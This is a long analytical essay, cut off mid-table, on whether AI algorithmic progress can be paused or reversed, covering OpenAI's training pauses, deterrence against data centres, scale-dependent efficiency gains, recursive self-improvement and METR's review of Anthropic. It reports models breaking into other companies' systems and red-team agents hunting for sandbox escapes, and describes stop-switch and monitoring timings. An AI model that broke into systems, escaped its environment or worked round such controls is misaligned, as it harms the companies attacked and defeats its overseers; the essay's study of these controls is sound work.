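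This was OpenAI's second pause in a few months. In August the company had disclosed that it halted some of its training for two weeks after a more serious incident, in which its models broke into other companies' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, while smaller ones continued.

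日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that during the September run, monitoring software detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. By November the company had a central system that tracks the models running on its research computers and, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 explains that the system acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has written a stop command into a particular program. If the control system breaks down, the models stop as well.

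These measures are a very good example of step 3. OpenAI halted its most valuable work for eleven days, and it can now interrupt a model very quickly, but it lost none of its findings. It still had its code, its records of earlier runs, its saved weights and staff who remembered all of it, so on October 1 they could continue from where they had stopped. If efficiency at OpenAI was growing 3-fold a year, and if the pause had stopped all progress, which it surely didn't, the company would have missed an improvement of about 3 percent in those eleven days.

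Reuters reports that during the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers released a corrected version after OpenAI told them about the flaw. These discoveries concerned security and would not have made training more efficient. Still, pausing the training of frontier models does not stop research unless the pause is designed to do so.

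The 35-second switch limits what a misbehaving model can do before people intervene, a benefit that doesn't require reversing any discovery. It works only on computers the operator controls. OpenAI can use it to stop a model running on its own machines, but not a copy of the same weights elsewhere.

### Threatening data centres

OpenAI paused by choice, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers how one state could make another stop. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligent AI, since the rival might dominate everyone else, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The other powers would sabotage the project first. They could begin with covert interference and, if that failed,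 go as far as bombing the data centres. Each state knows this, so none should dare to race for superintelligence alone. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already largely describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest that states spell out how they would escalate and put large data centres far from cities.

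Bombing a data centre leaves the discoveries and most of the staff in place. The target state loses some buildings and chips, which it can replace within a year or two, whereas a state that starts a nuclear war loses its cities. Meanwhile, its researchers keep looking for ways to use fewer chips. The attacker would have to be ready to strike again, and each time the target could be smaller. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after three years 3,700 chips could do the work that originally took 100,000, and the country might have hundreds of data centres of that size.

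Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a discouraging precedent. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm plan, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret weapons programme. The raid destroyed the reactor but not the expertise of the people who worked on it. But Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Whether the raid succeeded depends on whether Iraq would have got a bomb from the reactor, which historians dispute.

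Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a reasonable reply to the objection. Deterrence is supposed to work before anybody attacks, by making a race look pointless, so the threat only has to cover the project that a state would be racing to finish. A state that wants to be first to build a superintelligence needs more effective compute than anyone else, so it will want the largest data centres it can get, however efficient its methods are. Those data centres will remain conspicuous and vulnerable. The threat is much weaker against a state that is content to reach a capability after others have, because better methods keep reducing the hardware needed for that. The two cases call for different measures, and their strategy also proposes that states track AI chips and guard model weights to keep them from terrorists and other hostile groups.

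Even against a leading state, the threat requires rivals to know when to act. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a new training method, so a state could double its effective compute without building anything. Rivals who judged progress only by buildings would underestimate it, and nervous rivals might attack a data centre that was doing nothing unusual. Barnett also lists military force as a way to enforce an agreement in extreme cases. He acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it, but thinks that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to follow through. That may be right for states that have signed an agreement and let inspectors in, but without inspectors, leaders would have to decide whether to start a war based on a guess about *A*.

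## How much of an algorithmic gain survives on less hardware

Even a rival with good intelligence could not reduce *A* to a single number, because many methods pay off only in large training runs. Researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to new methods. If these effects are strong, a government that removes hardware also reverses part of the efficiency researchers have already gained and slows further gains. This is the main technical objection to treating algorithmic progress as irreversible.

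### Scaling curves with different slopes

A scaling curve is usually close to a straight line once we subtract the unavoidable loss, L₀, and use logarithmic scales for both loss and compute:

L − L₀ = *a* / *C*^α

Here *a* sets the height of the line and α sets its slope.

A better method that leaves α unchanged gives a second line parallel to the old one. The horizontal gap between the lines is the compute saved, and it is the same proportion in every run. A method with a larger α gives a steeper line, so the gap widens as runs grow. In a run of *C* operations, the new method does as well as the old one would with *G* × *C* operations, where

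*G* = *k* × *C*^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

The old method's slope is α₁, the new method's is α₂, and *k* depends on the heights and slopes of the lines. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is always *k*.

Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for *mixture of experts*, a design in which a model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. In his example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. The gains in the table for runs between those sizes are estimated by assuming straight lines between the known points.

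| Operations in the run | Gain from the new method | Operations the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.1× | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| 10^22 | 1.8× | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 10^24 | 3.1× | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 4.0× | 4.0 × 10^25 |

If a government took nine-tenths of a company's chips, the company's largest run would shrink from 10^25 operations to 10^24. The old method would need 4 × 10^25 operations to match the larger run and 3.1 × 10^24 to match the smaller one, so the tenfold cut in hardware would reduce the company's effective compute 13-fold. If its largest run shrank to 10^20 operations, the company would lose nearly all the benefit of the new method, but it would regain that benefit as soon as it had its chips again.

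The size of the gain from mixture of experts is uncertain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both estimates the gain rises with compute, but they are hard to reconcile because the larger gain is for the smaller run.

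### From the LSTM to the Transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured how some algorithmic gains change with scale. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a model at a time to see how much the compute requirement changed. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Most of the parts made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order made training 44 percent more efficient, a newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) 17 percent, and the choice of learning-rate schedule less than 5 percent. The largest gain, 87 percent, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

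The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains from four modern improvements had multiplied, training would have been 3.55 times as efficient. When the team reversed all four at once, efficiency differed by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than a real Model T because nothing else in it suits the engine. Testing improvements one at a time will therefore exaggerate what each contributes.

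The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a line to each family. The slope α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. The advantage was 7.9-fold in runs of about 10^15 operations and 29-fold at about 3 × 10^16. A Transformer with older parts had a slope of 0.089, so the refinements since 2017 had hardly changed the slope.

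To estimate the gains for real models, Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget. They estimate that at this size, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer made training 352 times as efficient. Rebalancing model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and improvements that don't depend on scale gave another 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of 10^16 operations, the efficiency gain over about a decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

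This is a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the lines extend about five powers of ten beyond them. The effect of scale might change over that range. If the gap between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the lines still matched the experiments at 10^16 operations. The LSTM might also scale better with tuning that few people have had reason to attempt since 2017. However, the scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in all the team's variations, so that finding is more certain than the exact figures.

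Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if everyone had stayed at 10^18 operations. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so a compute cap imposed after its invention would have allowed much smaller gains from then on.

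Because gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method an analyst compares against. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year and discovers nothing new. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, its efficiency would grow 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who used the LSTM comparison to predict how fast hidden chips would become more dangerous would be assuming discoveries that nobody was making.

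### Methods that make small models worse

Developers stopped using the LSTM long ago, so its slope has little bearing on what they would lose today. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested methods that developers use now. They trained two scaled-down versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, using nanoGPT, a simple open program. They added one method at a time and counted how many training steps the model needed to match an unmodified one. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

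| Method | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

A Transformer uses attention to relate each word to the others. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of that calculation, and sparse attention saves work by skipping some of the earlier words. Both harmed the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. The last two figures for the larger model look too low, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic but moves less data inside the chip, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

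Sanderson and colleagues call the first three methods in the table *compute-independent* and conclude that models would keep improving even if the world's hardware were frozen. That seems right, but the combined gain fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size. The drop may be an artifact of ending each run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run. If the drop is real, these methods help most when hardware is limited, and a developer who lost chips would find them more useful than before. Forethought cites research that found the same pattern for data filtering, which helps when compute is scarce but is unnecessary when there is enough.

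Henry Josephson, who worked on the nanoGPT experiments, guesses that methods that need large amounts of compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative historical gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of how such methods can help a developer short of chips. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was no more capable. But DeepSeek's most important methods, including mixture of experts, work best at scale, and DeepSeek had about 2,000 chips. A group with 20 chips could read about the same methods but get much less out of them.

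Post-training probably works similarly, although there is less evidence. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. A model learns from reinforcement only when some of its attempts succeed, and a weak model rarely succeeds at anything difficult. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to judge how well the model is doing, while GRPO compares several of the model's attempts with one another. PPO was the better choice when compute was limited, but when compute was plentiful, GRPO could match PPO while using less of it. A developer that lost most of its chips might therefore do best to return to PPO, the older method.

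### Measuring progress every few months

Critics have used scale-dependence to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. If past gains relied on growing compute, estimates based on them overstate how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing. Davidson agrees with this argument but thinks the correction is small.

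Davidson's reason is how he believes companies measure progress. In his example, a company compares its 2025 and 2026 methods and finds a 3.3-fold gain, but part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove that part, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. Davidson supposes they would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the gain is 2.5-fold. If the company repeats the comparison every few months, compute grows less between measurements and the error shrinks. Each new method soon becomes part of the baseline, so later growth in its benefit no longer counts as progress.

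If compute grows 5-fold a year and the company compares its methods every three months, it overstates the gain from the method in the first table by about 5 percent. An analyst who measured that gain once, at 10^25 operations, and assumed it also held at 10^20 would overstate it 3.6-fold.

Davidson's argument supports companies' own recent figures if the companies measure them the way he guesses they do. Outsiders can't check this, so he asks the companies to publish the data. His argument gives much weaker support to outsiders' estimates that span a decade. It also assumes that compute stays constant, but a developer that lost 90 percent of its chips would be working with smaller runs than those on which it had recently measured its methods.

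### What discoveries cost to make

A method whose benefit depends on scale can still take little compute to discover. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives this figure in a catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, the catalogue lists the total compute that the inventors reported using in their experiments.

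A strict cap on researchers' computing, set at either the total operations used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Nine of them took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers could check them without training a model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a method that spreads a model's training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

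The count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments and the larger runs in which other people confirmed that a method worked. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully than researchers with plenty of it. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap that would have been harmless in 2017 could block many discoveries now. If that growth continued, the typical new innovation in this group would take 10^24 operations in 2028.

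Researchers disagree about how close to full size an experiment needs to be. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that full-size training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near full size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson counters that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects of scale. A cap on hardware could still hurt research badly if it were low enough to rule out those medium-sized experiments.

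### How much research slows with fewer chips

For a rough estimate of the slowdown, we can borrow a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

speed of research = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If research speed scales with the square root of compute, the same human researchers with a fifth of the compute make progress about 2.2 times slower. Using an exponent of 0.43, inferred from a survey, instead of 0.5 gives almost the same answer.

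If AI systems do all the research, chips run both the researchers and their experiments, so a fivefold cut in chips reduces both inputs. Losing four-fifths of the AI researchers cuts useful labour by less than four-fifths, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. If useful labour grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, research slows by 5^0.75, or 3.3-fold. A reasonable guess is slightly higher, at 3.5-fold, because a shortage of chips might also make each AI researcher slower or less able, and experiments may matter more once research labour is plentiful.

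These estimates assume that the number and skill of human researchers don't change and that research isn't mainly waiting for outside data. The exponents are educated guesses meant for moderate cuts. If we apply the formula to a 90 percent cut in chips anyway, human research slows 3.2-fold. Another guess, based on interviews and surveys, implies a 2.5-fold slowdown. At 3-fold progress a year, better methods would have made up for the lost chips in 2.1 years. With research slowed this much, they would take between five and seven years.

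In the formula, extra researchers can also make up for any shortage of compute. In a stricter version, research has a top speed that no number of researchers can exceed. That speed is proportional to compute, so a fivefold cut in compute slows research fivefold if it is already at the limit. Estimates from other industries would put the top speed between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought considers anything below 10 times implausible, because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments and stop the failing ones early. It also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that experiments take less compute as methods improve. When *A* doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability.

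*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is much less optimistic about research on limited hardware. It models the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, halving the *growth rate* of compute halves the growth rate of task length. Taken literally, the model implies that progress would stop once the supply of chips stopped growing, even if researchers kept every chip they had. The paper concedes that the assumption behind this is contestable. Under the square-root formula, by contrast, researchers with a constant number of chips keep making progress at a constant speed. The two models therefore differ on whether a freeze on new chips would end algorithmic progress or only stop it from speeding up. Past data can't easily settle this because compute has grown throughout.

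### What comes back with the chips

Removing hardware limits the size of a developer's runs but doesn't change what a run of a given size can achieve. Suppose a dangerous capability took 4 × 10^25 operations before the method in Davidson's example and takes 10^25 now. Removing chips won't raise that requirement again. Anyone with enough hidden chips for 10^25 operations can still reach the capability, so inspectors can't safely miss more hidden computing just because the method helps less in smaller runs. That difference could even mislead them. If they tested the method only in runs of 10^20 operations, they would think the requirement had fallen by about 9 percent and would set their limit 3.6 times too high.

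Modest gains, such as layer normalisation, rotary encoding and careful data filtering, survive best on small hardware. A developer with a few chips keeps these and may benefit from them more than a large company does. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM shrinks in small training runs but was still nearly eightfold at 10^15 operations.

Mixture of experts and reinforcement learning for reasoning would go largely unused if the large clusters disappeared, but their full benefit would return if the hardware did. Multi-query attention also went largely unused for a time, though not because of government action. Its inventor published it in 2019, when most models were too small to need it, and developers adopted it as models grew.

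Researchers might not find other methods at all while a cap lasted, because those methods show their advantage only in runs larger than the cap allows. These are the only gains that a limit on hardware prevents, and it may only delay them. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as compute grows, because their advantage becomes too large to overlook. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might outperform an LSTM 100-fold at today's scale, compared with 1,000-fold for a good one. Researchers who regained their chips after a long cap could therefore make several large discoveries in quick succession.

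Until then, slower research would help inspectors considerably. If a fivefold cut in chips halved the pace, *A* would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Over five years, the amount of hidden computing that inspectors could safely miss would shrink about 16-fold instead of about 240-fold.

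## When AI systems make the discoveries

A company with plenty of chips can use them both for experiments and to run AI systems that do research. Step 5 of the argument is that these systems speed up discovery. Few people now doubt that they help. The disagreement is over whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so that progress keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, or whether the remaining discoveries get harder more quickly than the systems get better.

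### A model of research that feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it can be written as

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its speed. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then by the time *A* has quadrupled, the same effort produces half the growth.

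When people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them a company employs. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and that the effort they supply rises in proportion to *A*, because better methods let the same chips run more researchers or better ones. Then *A* takes the place of *R*:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows an example of each, in which the first doubling of *A* takes six months.

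| Doubling of *A* | Accelerating case (λ = 0.8, β = 0.5) | Fading case (λ = 0.5, β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.9 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth | 2.6 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth | 0.9 months | 39.0 months |
| All ten | 28 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings raise *A* about a thousandfold. At a constant pace, they would take five years. In the accelerating case, *A* would become infinite after 32 months, which can't happen, so λ or β would have to change before then.

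The growth rate in this equation can fall to zero but not below it. If a government stops all research, *R* is zero and *A* stays where it is. Economists who use the model therefore assume step 2, that nobody loses a discovery, from the start. The fading case doesn't keep *A* low either, because *A* still rises a thousandfold, though it takes longer.

### Estimates of λ and β

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the ratio of λ to β, which is the number of times *A* doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If AI systems do all the research, progress therefore accelerates when the ratio is above 1. The evidence from earlier kinds of software was noisy, but Eth and Davidson thought a ratio above 1 was quite plausible. They expected a shortage of compute for experiments to slow the process, though not necessarily to prevent it.

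Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at almost exactly 1, because they estimate that *A* and research effort have both grown about 3-fold a year. They ask how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by one point on Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale, instead of assuming that effort rises in proportion to *A*. By their calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each point increases the amount of research done by at least 15 percent.

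One estimate is that each additional point in a model's score makes engineers 9 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent a point, compounded, though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

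The 15 percent threshold assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year, which is the 2024 estimate. If they improve 6-fold a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, and at 10-fold it falls to 7 percent. On these higher estimates, the condition might already hold. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the return to better models is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it finds them useful.

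Cunningham and colleagues also think compute could be a bottleneck, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and to conduct experiments, and some methods help only in large training runs. A subtler limit comes from parts of the work that AI can't improve. Suppose half the cost of training comes from arithmetic that AI systems can speed up and half from something they can't. Even if they reduced the first half to nothing, *A* would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited rise a growth spurt, and it would look like the start of an explosion to anyone measuring *A* at the time.

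### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published in November 2026, is the best outside evidence on whether any of this is happening. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

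METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's scale, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was better than its scores showed, or that its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

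Without the internal data, a sceptic looking at public models could have attributed the whole change to a single jump, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He reports that an estimate published with one of Anthropic's released models was about 1.7-fold, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year.

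An acceleration can have causes other than AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, with other factors more important in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told it they had seen "signs of life".

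Readers have to take much of this on trust. The material Anthropic redacted included METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence about *A*. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

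Doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up in research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but not on this project.) Suppose compute and better methods each used to supply one doubling of effective compute in a given period. Methods must then supply three doublings to reach four in the same period, with compute growing as before. If research speed rises with the square root of labour, tripling it takes nine times the labour. Ideas have also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff put the figure at about twelve in informal reports to METR's researchers or colleagues.

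In Cotra's calculation, a company whose researchers work ten times as fast makes only twice as much progress, because its training compute and experimental compute haven't sped up too. That result is still alarming if one expects the speed-up to compound, a possibility Cotra takes seriously.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches the threshold when it observes *or expects* two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup. Progress here means improvement in the models, and doubling its pace is, by Cotra's arithmetic, a much higher bar than doubling the researchers' productivity.

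*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's position changed as it prepared to sell shares. In a filing on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 9 it wrote that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

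A company has good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores come at the end of months of research and waiting for them means deciding too late. But outsiders can't examine a forecast they haven't seen, as they can a score. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Even the observed figures were open to argument. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than twofold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

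### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technology investor and science-fiction writer, has argued since 2014 that self-improvement will not cause a runaway increase in intelligence. His main reason is that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence. If the effort needed rises with the square of the target intelligence, a designer with twice the ability could produce only 1.4 times the result. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it would then design a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. If we treat Naam's "intelligence" as *A*, this is like setting λ to 1 and β to 2 in the growth model. Each doubling of *A* would take twice as long as the one before.

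Naam also points out that we have seen loops like this before. Intel employed tens of thousands of clever people who used enormous amounts of computing power to design better processors, then used those processors to design the next generation. This loop helped to keep Moore's law going for decades, but the time between doublings did not shrink towards zero. Intel as a whole was already far more capable than any human being, and it still needed about two years for each step.

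Research on other industries supports him. Companies in farming and semiconductors have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues list further, AI-specific reasons for doubt. The economy may not grow fast enough to pay for the hardware. AI systems might also become excellent at tasks whose results a computer can check while staying mediocre at the open-ended judgment that leads to a breakthrough like the Transformer.

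METR's findings don't refute Naam's view, which allows for very rapid progress while people keep adding chips. One year of doubled progress is consistent with both a growth spurt and the first stage of an explosion. Naam's Intel example is less convincing than it used to be, because Intel could not copy its best engineers or run them faster, whereas an AI company can copy its best model until it runs out of chips to run the copies on.

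If Naam is right, officials will have more time, but as in the fading case, *A* will not fall.

### When skill moves from people to weights

If AI doubled the growth rate of *A*, a 3-fold gain each year would become a 9-fold gain. By the time a law that took two years had passed, *A* would be 81 times its starting level, compared with 9 times at the old rate. Even METR's quick investigation would have had trouble keeping up, because *A* would have risen 59 percent during its eleven weeks instead of 26 percent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on September 12, during those eleven weeks, while his own company continued to accelerate.

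Automated research also keeps the skill in model weights instead of in people. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that nuclear weapons designers would retire and nobody would replace them. But an owner can store a model's weights on a drive with the software that runs them and, given suitable chips, start the model decades later with the same abilities. The weights can also be copied in hours, whereas human designers took years to pass on their judgment.

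Model weights already contain some of the know-how for training language models. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for a better model, it tried and tested a series of improvements. The resulting model was poor because the system had so little compute. Choosing what to try next is harder than carrying out the steps, but models are improving at that too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

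This weakens the hope that skill will fade during a long halt, but it could also make skill easier to lose in one way. Engineers who leave the debugging of training runs to AI systems will get out of practice. After some years, most of the working knowledge might exist only in the weights of a few private models. Someone who deleted every copy would then destroy more skill than they could by dispersing a human team, but no one else could confirm that every copy was gone.

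Rules for researchers also become less effective. The research ban that Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement proposes relies on frightening off nearly everyone who might break it. Deterrence works best when a project needs dozens of rare specialists, since most of them will refuse and a few may report it. One determined person with a capable model and enough chips needs no colleagues. This also weakens Barnett's point that it would be hard to recruit for a secret programme without attracting attention.

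Regulators would have to direct more of their rules at chips and at what companies let models do. Anthropic plans similar oversight of its own work. Zinner reports that the company intends to keep records of its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves." Automated researchers use electricity for every thought, whereas human researchers can think of a new method away from a computer, so an inspector who can measure what the chips are doing has more evidence than when humans did the research.

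### A month of automated research

Suppose a laboratory lets an AI model do research for a month. The model finds twenty improvements that each make training 5 percent more efficient, and together they raise *A* about 2.7-fold. Alarmed by its success, the directors stop the research and delete the model.

| Where to look | What is left | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Twenty changes to the training program | Going back to last month's version and erasing every later copy and backup |
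| Logs | The results of each experiment, including the failures | Erasing them |
| Papers and reports | The model's explanations of what it found | Erasing them from shared drives, laptops and email |
| Memory | The main ideas that staff read about, and the knowledge that a month was enough | Nothing |
| Other models | Anything the laboratory trained with the new methods or on the logs | Deleting those models too |

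The directors have deleted the model that did the research but kept its results. Training a similar model now takes about 38 percent as much compute, so by this measure the laboratory is closer to automated research than if it had trained the same model and never used it.

To reverse the month's progress, the directors would have to erase the code, logs and reports as well. The effect would depend on how much the staff had read. If they remembered five of the twenty improvements well enough to make them again, *A* would settle at about 1.3 times its original value. If nobody had read anything, *A* would return to 1. People can therefore reliably delete only the discoveries that nobody has understood. A month's work could go unread in this way, because a model can produce results far faster than people can study them, and even Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first account of its 3-SAT algorithm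 unreadable.

Even then, the reversal would last only if no other laboratory was using a similar model to ask similar questions, nobody had stolen the files, and the directors chose not to repeat the research. They know that a month of automated research produces twenty improvements, and they have the recipe for the model that found them, so they could recover everything in the time it takes to retrain the model plus one month. To prevent that, they would have to delete the recipe too, but the staff would still remember a good deal of it.

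### Starting when a rival might

The directors in that example had no competitor. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, examines the choice with two players, who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, but each project also causes expected damage *r* to each player.

People often describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Conitzer shows that whether it is one depends on the size of the risk and on whether two projects are more dangerous than one. A second project adds no danger if self-improving AI always ends in catastrophe or never does.

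| Expected damage *r* | If the risks of two projects add up | If two projects are no riskier than one |
|---|---|---|
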